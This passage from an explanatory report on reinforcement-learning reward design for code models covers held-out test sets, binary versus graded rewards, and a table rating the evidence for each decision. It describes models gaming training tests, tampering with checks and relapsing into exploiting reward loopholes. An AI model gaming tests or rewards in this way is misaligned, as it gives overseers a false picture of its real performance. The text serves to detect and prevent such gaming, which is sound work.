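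The designer also needs a second set of tests that never affects the reward, and should run it on programs that pass the training tests. The 60% model produces about 300 such programs in one step. If none of them fails the second set, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the model's passes are false. The 1% model needs about 60 steps to produce that many, so it makes sense to check every one. A failure may be an ordinary bug rather than gaming, so someone has to read a sample of the failed programs. The designer should also measure success on problems outside the training set, because a model can memorize its training problems.

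The 1% model can switch to the binary reward once about a quarter of its groups are mixed, at a success rate of about 3.5%. One of Clay and colleagues' models started at that rate and learned from a binary reward. If partial credit keeps rising but full passes don't appear, as with the PREPEND tasks in *RL Grokking Recipe*, the designer should stop and change the problems or the score. For the 60% model, the designer will need to change the problems before the reward. At a success rate of about 92%, half of its groups contain only correct programs and provide no training signal. Harder problems restore the signal but make gaming more attractive, so the designer should check for gaming more often.

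If the training reward rises while the score on the second set of tests falls, the designer should stop, close the loophole and restart from a checkpoint saved before the gaming began. Continuing to train the same model on a corrected reward is riskier. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, a model trained this way retained what it had learned about the loopholes and quickly exploited them again when the flawed reward came back.

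No experiment has tested this plan as a whole. The table separates the parts supported by direct evidence from those based on calculation or judgement.

| Decision | Basis |
|---|---|
| Binary reward for the 60% model | Experiments, mostly with single runs |
| Easier problems or SFT for the 1% model | Experiments, though unrelated easy problems can do harm |
| Graded reward first, then binary | Experiments, with success on some tasks and failure on others |
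| Ceiling on partial credit | HERO's results support the idea; the value of 0.1 comes from calculation |
| Subtracting the score of a trivial program | Judgement |
| Hardened environment | Experiment on finished models; its use in training is judgement |
| No reward for detected tampering | Experiments with smaller penalties; the full penalty is judgement |
| Switching when a quarter of groups are mixed | Judgement, based on one toy experiment |
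| Restarting from an earlier checkpoint | Judgement, based on one experiment with relapse |
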